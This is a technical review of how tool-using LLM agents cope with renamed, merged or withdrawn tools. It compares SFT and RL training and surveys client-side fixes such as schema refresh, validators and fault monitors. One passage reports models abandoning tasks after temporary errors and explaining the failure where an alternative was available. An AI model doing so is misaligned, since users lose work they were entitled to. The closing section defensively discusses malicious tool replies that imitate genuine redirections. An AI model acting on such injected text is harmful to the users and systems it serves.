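| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
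| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

In all four cases, SFT made the model worse and RL made it better, although RL's gains on the card game were small. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT is what we would expect if the model kept answering "north" when the prompt offered only "left" and "right".

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of deprecation errors. During training, a checking program responds to each answer with a reward and a short text, and the model can then revise its answer. RL raised the score under the new card rule by 5.99 points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round and the same amount of computation. RL seems to generalise better when the model can practise acting on feedback within a task, as it would with a server whose tools change.

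### Whether fixed prompts are to blame

Lin and colleagues argue that training prompts that never vary cause the problem, not SFT itself. Their main test uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then changed the command names in the prompt to numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

They also built a "fake" version, in which the prompt asks for numbers but the game still accepts only the original words, so a model should fail if it follows the prompt and succeed if it ignores it. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

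| Training | Original words | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| SFT, varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| SFT, fixed names, with reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| SFT, varied names, with reasoning | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| RL after a little SFT | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 0 |

The SFT model trained with fixed command names completely ignored the new instructions. Choosing four random words as the command names for each training example, and defining them in the prompt, solved this. The same SFT method then scored higher than RL under all three sets of new names.

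The comparison with RL has some weaknesses. Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests (leaving out the fake version), which inflates every method's scores. The recordings with reasoning came from another model that had been trained with RL. The RL version of their second model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved only 43% of puzzles even with the original words, so its low scores under new names are weak evidence about generalisation.

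Unvarying prompts are also only part of the explanation. In a version of the card game, Qwen trained on recordings with a fixed rule and no reasoning scored 23% when face cards counted as 5. Adding reasoning to the recordings raised this to 90% with the rule still fixed. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes a related criticism of the debate, noting that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning and that conditions in such comparisons vary considerably.

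*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), a theoretical reply, also emphasises the data. It proves that, in a simplified model with K ways of solving a problem, SFT generalises to new mixtures of those ways if each makes up at least 1/log K of the training answers. In this model, RL generalises to any mixture because it explores and learns a more balanced set of answers. The theorem does not cover tool calls, but static recordings would fail its condition for SFT anyway because they contain no recoveries from deprecation errors.

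The fake version of Sokoban is the most revealing test for outdated tool descriptions. It corresponds to a prompt that describes `Init_DB` while the server still runs `LoadDB`. SFT with fixed names did well by relying on memory, the opposite of trusting the prompt too much. SFT with varied names and RL both taught the model to follow its prompt, and both scored zero when the prompt was wrong. The printed prompt shows the state of the puzzle but has no place for an error message, so the test did not measure recovery. It does show that a model can pass the usual tests of generalisation and remain fully vulnerable to an outdated description.

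### Renaming and merging tools after RL

Chu and colleagues changed the names of actions, while Kim and colleagues changed tools in their household experiment. That experiment is a useful check on the claim that RL generalises because every trained model in it went through RL.

In the adapted version of ALFWorld, a household simulation, an agent moves to a drawer by writing `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. The agent receives a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action.

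The agents trained with one of three levels of guidance:

- **Low:** each tool has a one-line description, and each reply reports only what happened.
- **Medium:** each reply also lists the tools the agent can use at that moment.
- **High:** the descriptions also explain when each tool works and how it relates to others, and each reply names the object the agent is carrying.

After training, Kim and colleagues changed the tools in two ways and updated the descriptions to match. In the milder change, all 13 tools got new names and parameters, so `Go` became `NavigateTo` and the parameter `receptacle` became `destination`. The stronger change merged the tools into five, as described earlier. Moving to a drawer now required `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`, and the same tool opened and closed containers.

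The next table shows the percentage of 274 test tasks that Qwen2.5-7B completed, averaged over three runs. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps taken from the same situation, which helps identify the useful steps in a long task.

| Training | Guidance | Original tools | Renamed | Merged into five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Medium | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
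| None | High | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Low | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Medium | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | High | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Low | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Medium | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | High | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

Renaming the tools did this model little harm, but merging them did much more. With GRPO and low guidance, merging lowered its score from 55.6% to 2.7%, well below the untrained model's 13.5%. RL on a fixed set of tools can therefore leave a model worse at using changed tools than it was before training, much as static SFT can. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B was even more fragile, and renaming alone lowered its score from 56.0% to 19.7% under the same setup.

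After the merger, 81.2% of calls by the GiGPO agent with low guidance were malformed, as were 75.1% of calls by the one with medium guidance. The agents wrote names such as `GoTo`, `GoToLocation` and `goto_dresser`, which were neither the tools they had trained on nor the ones in the prompt. They had apparently learned to expect a separate tool for each action and made up plausible names. With high guidance, 95.7% of calls had a valid form, but the simulator rejected about a third of those because the action was impossible at that moment.

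A likely reason is that agents trained with low guidance had little to gain from reading the prompt. The prompt always listed the same 13 tools, and an agent could learn what each one did by trial and error. The fuller descriptions included conditions that affected the next move, and the list of usable tools changed from step to step, so agents trained with them had a reason to keep reading. This does not fully explain the results, because medium guidance protected the GRPO agent well but the GiGPO agent hardly at all.

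The training penalized invalid calls, but only slightly. An episode had at most 50 turns, so even an agent that spent 49 of them on invalid calls would lose only 4.9 points, less than half the reward for success. The error message for a malformed call was only "Invalid tool format", which didn't show the correct format. The agents kept guessing even though the correct format was in their prompts.

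Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the GiGPO agent with low guidance fell from 54.7% to 33.5% after the tools changed. In both settings, however, the new descriptions were correct, so the experiments test whether a model will read a new description. A model that passes could still rely too much on an old one.

### Errors that call for persistence

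*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 kinds of disturbance, including tool errors, to 199 short tasks from five older benchmarks. Across 21 models, typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and distracting extra tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20. Errors during execution lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average. Misleading information about a tool's cost or speed lowered it by about 40, often because a model chose a tool whose name sounded cheap or fast even though its description listed a higher cost.

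To test execution errors, the testers intercept the model's first call, return a message such as a timeout or a refused login, and give the model a second turn. Four versions of Qwen2.5-3B allow a fairly direct comparison of training methods. Accuracy after an error is accuracy without errors minus the reported drop.

| Training | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy after an error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
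| Untuned | 60.8 | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| SFT on clean examples | 59.8 | 2.1 | 57.7 |
| RL on clean examples | 63.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
| RL on randomised examples | 64.3 | 41.2 | 23.1 |

SFT almost eliminated the model's ability to continue after an error, while RL on clean examples left most of it intact. The drops are uncertain by about 7 points either way, far less than the gap between SFT and RL, so this is good evidence that RL does less damage, at least to this ability.

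The randomised version uses an idea from robotics, where engineers vary a simulator's physics during training so that the real world will look like one more variation. Zhou and colleagues replaced about 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones that had typos, duplicate tools or misleading tool information. They left out execution errors to see whether robustness would carry over to them. It partly did, and the drop shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points, or by about 27%.

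That improves on ordinary RL, but the drop is still about as large as the untuned model's. The training could hardly have done more, because its reward scored calls against stored correct answers and no live server ever returned an error. The model never practiced reading a failure message and choosing what to do next.

The model seems instead to have learned to try again after an error. After RL on clean examples, it failed 808 of the 1,194 tests with execution errors, and in 380 of those failures it made no second call. After randomised training, it failed 702 and made no second call in about 240. Failures with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462. The model tried again more often, and many of the extra attempts succeeded.

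The benchmark gives full credit for retrying the correct tool, which is the right response to a timeout but not to a withdrawn tool. A model that has learned to try again after any error might call `LoadDB` more often than before. Even in the "schema drift" disturbance, which sounds closest to an outdated description, the model is told only that a response had the wrong format, and the correct second call still uses the original tool.

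As with PAFT, training on general variety helped less than training on the specific problem. After RL on clean examples, accuracy on tasks with misleading tool information was 18.8%. Training on the other kinds of disturbance raised it to 23.0%, and including misleading information in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%.

### Choosing between SFT, RL and SFT followed by RL

The choice of training method matters less than whether the training includes outdated descriptions. With only clean recordings and an unchanging server, RL should preserve more of the model's existing response to errors, but neither method will train the model to treat a description as possibly outdated. If the recordings can include recoveries from deprecation errors, SFT is more practical, because RL takes more computation (the main experiments by Kim and colleagues used about 1,800 GPU-hours for 48 training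 runs) and needs a server that can respond to any call the model makes.

RL is more attractive when the tools will change in ways the developer cannot list in advance. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), a study of tool use in several languages, found that RL added consistent but incremental gains to SFT, and helped most with unfamiliar tools or argument structures. However, *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) notes that small or weakly prepared models often fail to benefit from RL, while good SFT data alone can work well.

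Starting with RL alone is seldom practical for a model that cannot yet write tool calls. Every run that Chu and colleagues started without SFT failed because the base model wrote long, unstructured answers that the checking program could not score. They note that other base models may not need SFT first. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), which trains models to use chemistry tools, includes an optional short round of SFT because RL alone is slow to teach the call format.

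SFT followed by RL, the order ToolMaster also uses, is therefore a sensible default if the SFT stage is short. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to a checkpoint with too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept falling back on the old one. This is probably because, as in the calculation with eight attempts, a model that almost never departs from its training produces almost no successful departures for RL to reward. Adding some recoveries to the SFT data would help, since the model would then begin RL able to switch tools some of the time.

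The SFT data can also affect whether a model keeps using tools during RL. In *PRIOR*, Hu and colleagues applied the same RL recipe to models fine-tuned on three different SFT datasets. All three models reached similar accuracy in training, but one called tools more often as RL went on, one called them less often, and one almost stopped calling them. The SFT trajectories for the model that almost stopped contained much less reasoning before each call, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a possible cause.

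According to their theoretical analysis, if the reward depends only on the final answer, RL increases tool use only when attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them. Training on a changing server that rejects too many calls could therefore teach a model to answer from memory instead of finding the replacement tool. Questions like the one about coffee prices limit this risk, because the model is unlikely to guess the answer.

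The most direct design for the RL stage is to put an outdated tool description in the prompt for some tasks and a correct one for the rest, and to include a few temporary errors. None of the RL experiments above trained a model this way, so a developer who tries it should test the model with outdated descriptions before and after RL.

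## Catching outdated descriptions while the model is running

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the client, the software between the model and the server. The client can correct an outdated description, make an error message more prominent or stop a bad call. It makes sense to start with the easiest of these and add others if the model keeps failing.

### Refreshing the description

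The simplest measure is to fetch the tool list again, which a client can do when it receives an MCP change notice or a deprecation error. In the coffee example, the client would receive the error from `LoadDB`, fetch the list and put the description of `InitializeDatabase` in the prompt before the model wrote its next call. The prompt would then no longer conflict with the server's reply.

Replacing the old description takes a little extra computation. Model services often save their computation for text they have already processed, but after a change near the top of the prompt, they have to process everything that follows it again. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) note in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that some practitioners only add to the end of the prompt for this reason. Adding the new description there preserves the saved computation, but leaves the outdated description in the prompt,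 where the model can still follow it.

A client can also fetch a description only when the model needs it. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao et al., 2026) presents a system in which models call tools by writing Python code. The prompt lists only the names of the services, and the model types two question marks after a tool's name to get its full description. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate from 61.3% to 68.1% and cut its token use per task from 129,000 to 44,000. The simulated tools never changed, so the experiment did not test outdated descriptions. But a description that the client fetches from the server just before a call has little time to go out of date.

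Refreshing leaves old calls in the conversation, which the model may copy, and does nothing about tool names the model remembers from training.

### Error messages that name the replacement

Server operators can make their error messages more useful. Woo and colleagues cite a study in which feedback that named the allowed alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50.

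Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested software that adds a warning to suspicious tool results, along with a list of other tools the agent could use. Without the list, the warning had no measurable benefit. Restoring the list raised task completion by 11.4 percentage points. Including details of what had gone wrong made no detectable difference, although the test could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

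A deprecation error should therefore include the new tool's name and parameters. The errors in ToolQA-D already do, but the static model still ignores them, so a developer may also need to change where the error appears.

Woo and colleagues gave open models the same errors in different positions and recorded how the models responded. Some errors named a value that the model had to change, much as a deprecation error names a new tool. When these errors stayed in the tool's reply, five of the six models corrected the call in 2% to 80% of cases. When the client instead removed the failed call and restated the error in a note attached to the user's request, the same five models nearly always acted correctly.

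Removing the failed call made Llama-3.3-70B much less likely to stop after an error that no retry could fix. It stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary layout, but in only 2% when the failed call was missing. Keeping the call and putting the note in a new user turn raised the rate to 100%. In histories from real coding sessions, the same layout raised the share of correct next actions by 34.4 percentage points in both models tested. The note also contained a sentence of advice, so these gains can't be attributed to its position alone.

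None of these experiments used a model with static SFT on the tools in question. Moving the error might not stop such a model from calling `LoadDB`, but it is easy to try.

### Limits on repeated calls

A client can refuse to send a call that has already failed several times, but checking only for exact copies would miss most repeated calls. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted tool faults into 24 multi-step tasks and tested six models. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault. They used identical arguments each time in 0.8% to 1.8% of trials.

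Some of those repeats were probably legitimate, since an agent may need one tool for three different lookups. A better limit would count calls to the same tool that return the same kind of error.

The right number of retries depends on whether the failure is temporary or permanent. *When Tools Fail* (2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests both kinds. After a clear deprecation error, the model should not call `LoadDB` again. After a timeout, one or two retries are reasonable if repeating the call is safe.

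Retrying a failed call isn't always safe, because the server may have carried out the action without confirming it. An agent that retries a payment after a timeout may pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking whether the intended result already exists before sending the call again.

A retry limit saves time and money, but it does not complete the task. When the client reaches the limit, it should refresh the tool list or ask the model for a new plan. *CAR* (2026) uses replanning to get agents out of repeated local retries. Several agent frameworks already include retry handlers, and Google's allows up to three retries with advice to the model. Woo and colleagues surveyed these handlers in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of them. With `LoadDB`, all three retries would fail unless the advice led the model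 to switch.

### Checking calls against the live schema

A client can also check each call before sending it. SchemaShield-Lite, the method that *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* introduces, combines such a check with one chance to repair the call:

1. A "canonical card" restates each tool's name, description, required fields and data types in a compact standard format.
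2. A program checks the call's tool name, required fields and structure, and lists any errors.
3. If it finds errors, the model writes a new call with the task, the card, the invalid call and the error list in its prompt. If the first call had no tool name, the model chooses a tool from the visible list before this step.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 dialogues from DICE-Bench and 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). They added examples with old field names to the tool descriptions, renamed parameters, and added distractor tools with similar descriptions. With these changes in place, SchemaShield-Lite raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-Bench and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL.

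A second attempt alone helped very little. The table gives accuracy from a separate set of runs, which is why some figures differ slightly.

| Method | DICE-Bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Plain retry with the same prompt | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Retry with a list of tool names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Some of the gain is unrelated to the tool changes. In the main run, the method corrected 29 answers on DICE-Bench and 45 on BFCL, but the model had also got 10 and 12 of these wrong, respectively, before the tools changed. The method did not introduce errors on any questions the model had originally got right. Repairs increased token use by 33% on DICE-Bench and 47% on BFCL.

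The benefit also depends on the model. On BFCL, the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 63.5% to 84.5%, but Llama-4-Scout improved only from 63.5% to 66.5%. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool name, so the repair step had no tool to work with. GPT-4o-mini had lost little accuracy, and repair raised its score from 84.0% to 86.0%.

One result on DICE-Bench seems to contradict the idea that outdated descriptions are dangerous. Adding only the old examples lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, or four questions out of 300. Renaming parameters reduced the number of correct answers by two, and adding one distractor tool reduced it by 14, almost as many as all three changes together.

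This setting is much easier than a wholly outdated prompt. The prompt always showed the current parameters, so the model only had to prefer a correct definition to an old example beside it. In ToolQA-D, the definition is wrong too, and the model gets the correction only after a call fails. Xu and colleagues found that old calls did considerable harm even when the definition was correct, but those were the agent's own successful calls from earlier in the conversation, which may influence the agent more than a line in a description.

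The difference also determines what a validator can catch. SchemaShield-Lite checks calls against the tools in the prompt. If all the tool descriptions there are outdated, a call to `LoadDB` with `DBName` matches them and passes. The client therefore needs to check calls against a schema it has just fetched from the server.

A client with the live schema could put it in the prompt, but checking each call against that schema would still catch outdated calls that the model copied from the conversation or learned in training. The check could also catch the calendar request that still uses `attendees` instead of `guests`, if the validator rejects unknown fields as well as missing ones.

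### Letting the system rewrite its descriptions

If the server's own description is wrong, fetching it again won't help, so the system has to learn from using the tool. ToolEVO's `UpdateTool` does this within a single task, while other systems save their corrections to reuse in later tasks.

*Beyond Static Toolsets* (Wu, Meij and Yilmaz, 2026) presents ContDa, which revises documentation as a collection of tools grows and changes. According to the project's code repository, *ContDa* by Bingo-W, a language model invents user requests for each new tool. The system tries the tool, and the model rewrites the tool's description based on the replies. It then groups similar tools and adds notes on how they differ, which might also help with the distractor problem.

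Wu and colleagues tested ContDa on two benchmarks with three patterns of change. It consistently improved average performance, mainly by discovering what new tools could do, and agents failed only a limited number of tasks they had previously solved. ContDa explores new tools at each step, so it would re-examine a tool that changed under its old name only if it counted that tool as new.

I-PTC uses errors from ordinary work to correct tool descriptions. After each batch of tasks, a model reads the failed code, the error messages and the original descriptions, then writes a one- or two-sentence correction for each affected tool. Later agents receive the correction along with the tool's description.

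On 100 tasks, agents made an average of 181.3 tool errors without these updates and between 82.3 and 94.3 when updates came at least every 20 tasks. But the pass rate did not improve. It was 81.8% without updates and between 80.3% and 80.8% with them, so the agents had evidently been recovering from most of the errors anyway, and the updates mainly spared them wasted calls.

A model trained with static SFT could benefit more from the notes because it often fails to recover by itself, but only if it follows its prompt rather than its memory of the training tools. Mao and colleagues did not test this.

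The best wording also differs between models. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added or removed 17 kinds of information in tool documentation and tested three models on the same tasks. Of the 17 changes, 12 helped at least one model but harmed or did not help another. For example, removing the labels marking parameters as optional hurt GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 7.5 points.

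Their system therefore rewrites the documentation for a particular agent, using that agent's failed runs, and keeps the version that does best on separate test queries. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with the original documentation. The system needs queries with known correct outcomes and takes about 13 minutes per tool, which is practical for an important tool but slow for responding to an unexpected change.

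Saved corrections can be wrong. Mao and colleagues warn that an incorrect note may persist and affect later tasks, and they recommend checking notes before saving them and keeping a way to undo them. *GraphSeek* (2026), a system for analysing graph data, has similar safeguards for edits that a model proposes to its tools. It checks each edit, runs a trial against the live schema and saves a separate version. It can also require a person's approval. The equivalent trial for a rewritten description would be to make the call it describes and inspect the result.

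### When the answer is wrong but looks right

The changes that are hardest to catch produce no error. Suppose `FilterDB` used to include the last day of a date range and now leaves it out. A request for prices from 1 to 8 March still returns a list, but it ends on 7 March. Refreshing the schema won't reveal the change if the parameters are the same, and a validator will accept the call.

Kraishan measured how often agents notice such problems. In some trials, the tool call produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. In others, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded normally, so the 58.8% probably overstates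 how often they detected the fault.

A language model judged whether the agents had noticed, and its labels agreed with a human's in 85.9% of the cases that both coded. That agreement is high enough to support a 32-point gap. Telling agents to check whether each result was what they expected made no measurable difference, although Kraishan tried this with only one pair of related models. Models trained to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts.

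A permanent change may be harder to notice than these one-time faults. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal an error in time, too late or not at all. If `FilterDB` always omits the last day, a second query will omit it too, and the two results will agree.

Testing the tool outside the agent's task is more promising. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied a similar problem in code that language models had repaired after software updates. Their 73 tasks cover documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. After one change, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` prints 3. After another, a sum becomes more accurate and no longer matches the totals in a stored ledger.

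They built a set of possible repairs for each task and measured how many wrong ones would pass a check before release. A check with typical inputs passed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that targeted the change described in the release notes cut this to 6.5%. When a language model that had not seen the repairs wrote up to three such inputs from the notes, 7.0% passed.

The check was less reliable in harder tests. When the researchers added wrong repairs that matched the old output on typical inputs, 16.8% of them passed. In a separate experiment where models wrote complete programs, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna produced few wrong programs, so its figures are less certain.

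A developer could apply the same idea to live tools. For `FilterDB`, the useful test is to query a date range whose last day has a known price, because a query well inside the range would return the same answer before and after the change. The developer would save the old server's reply and repeat the query regularly. This goes beyond what *Accepted but Wrong* tested. It is easiest when the server's operator publishes release notes, because otherwise the developer has to guess which behaviour might change.

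Software can also check ordinary results for values that break a known pattern. Panthi and Abdelfattah built monitors that learn rules from normal runs, for example that a price is always positive or that one field always equals another. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor adds its warning and the list of alternative tools. On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

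The monitors detected only about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. They caught 83% of the faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 22% of those hidden in plausible text. In 114 pairs of runs without any fault, false alarms turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures. The monitors would probably miss a shortened date range, since every price in it is genuine.

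### Trusting the server too much

Measures that make a model respond to errors may also make it stop relying on a correct tool description after a temporary fault. Training on withdrawn tools carries the same risk.

There is some evidence that models give up too easily. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that models tended to abort tasks after temporary tool errors, and that GPT-5 was especially prone to explain the failure instead of trying an alternative. In tests by Woo and colleagues, five of six models repeated the correct call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. These models had no special training on deprecation errors, so the results don't show whether such training makes the problem worse.

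Software that classifies errors for the model can misclassify them too. Woo and colleagues built a program that adds advice to failed calls. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, it raised success by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of these errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. The harm could last longer if a system also rewrites its tool descriptions, because a temporary server problem could lead it to add a note that steers every later agent away from a working tool.

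A malicious reply is a more serious danger. Text from a compromised server or a stranger's web page can imitate a genuine redirection. *AgentCheck* (2026) includes hostile content in tool replies and descriptions among the faults it tests, and an agent passes only if it does not act on that content. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* warns that automatic repair could hide the addition of a malicious tool and recommends checking where new tools come from.

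None of these studies measured whether teaching a model to follow deprecation errors also makes it more likely to follow malicious ones. This seems plausible, since in both cases the model replaces its instructions with text from a tool. Moving an error into a user turn could add to the risk, because the server's text would then appear where the user's instructions normally do.

A client can reduce both risks by checking a redirection before the model acts on it. After an error from `LoadDB`, it can fetch the tool list directly from the server. If `LoadDB` is still there, the error may be temporary, and the client can retry if the call is safe to repeat. If `LoadDB` is gone and `InitializeDatabase` has appeared, the switch is probably genuine. This check protects against false instructions in a tool's output, but not against a compromised server, which also controls the list. The client should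 therefore ask a person before it lets a replacement tool do anything the old one could not, such as sending data elsewhere or spending money.
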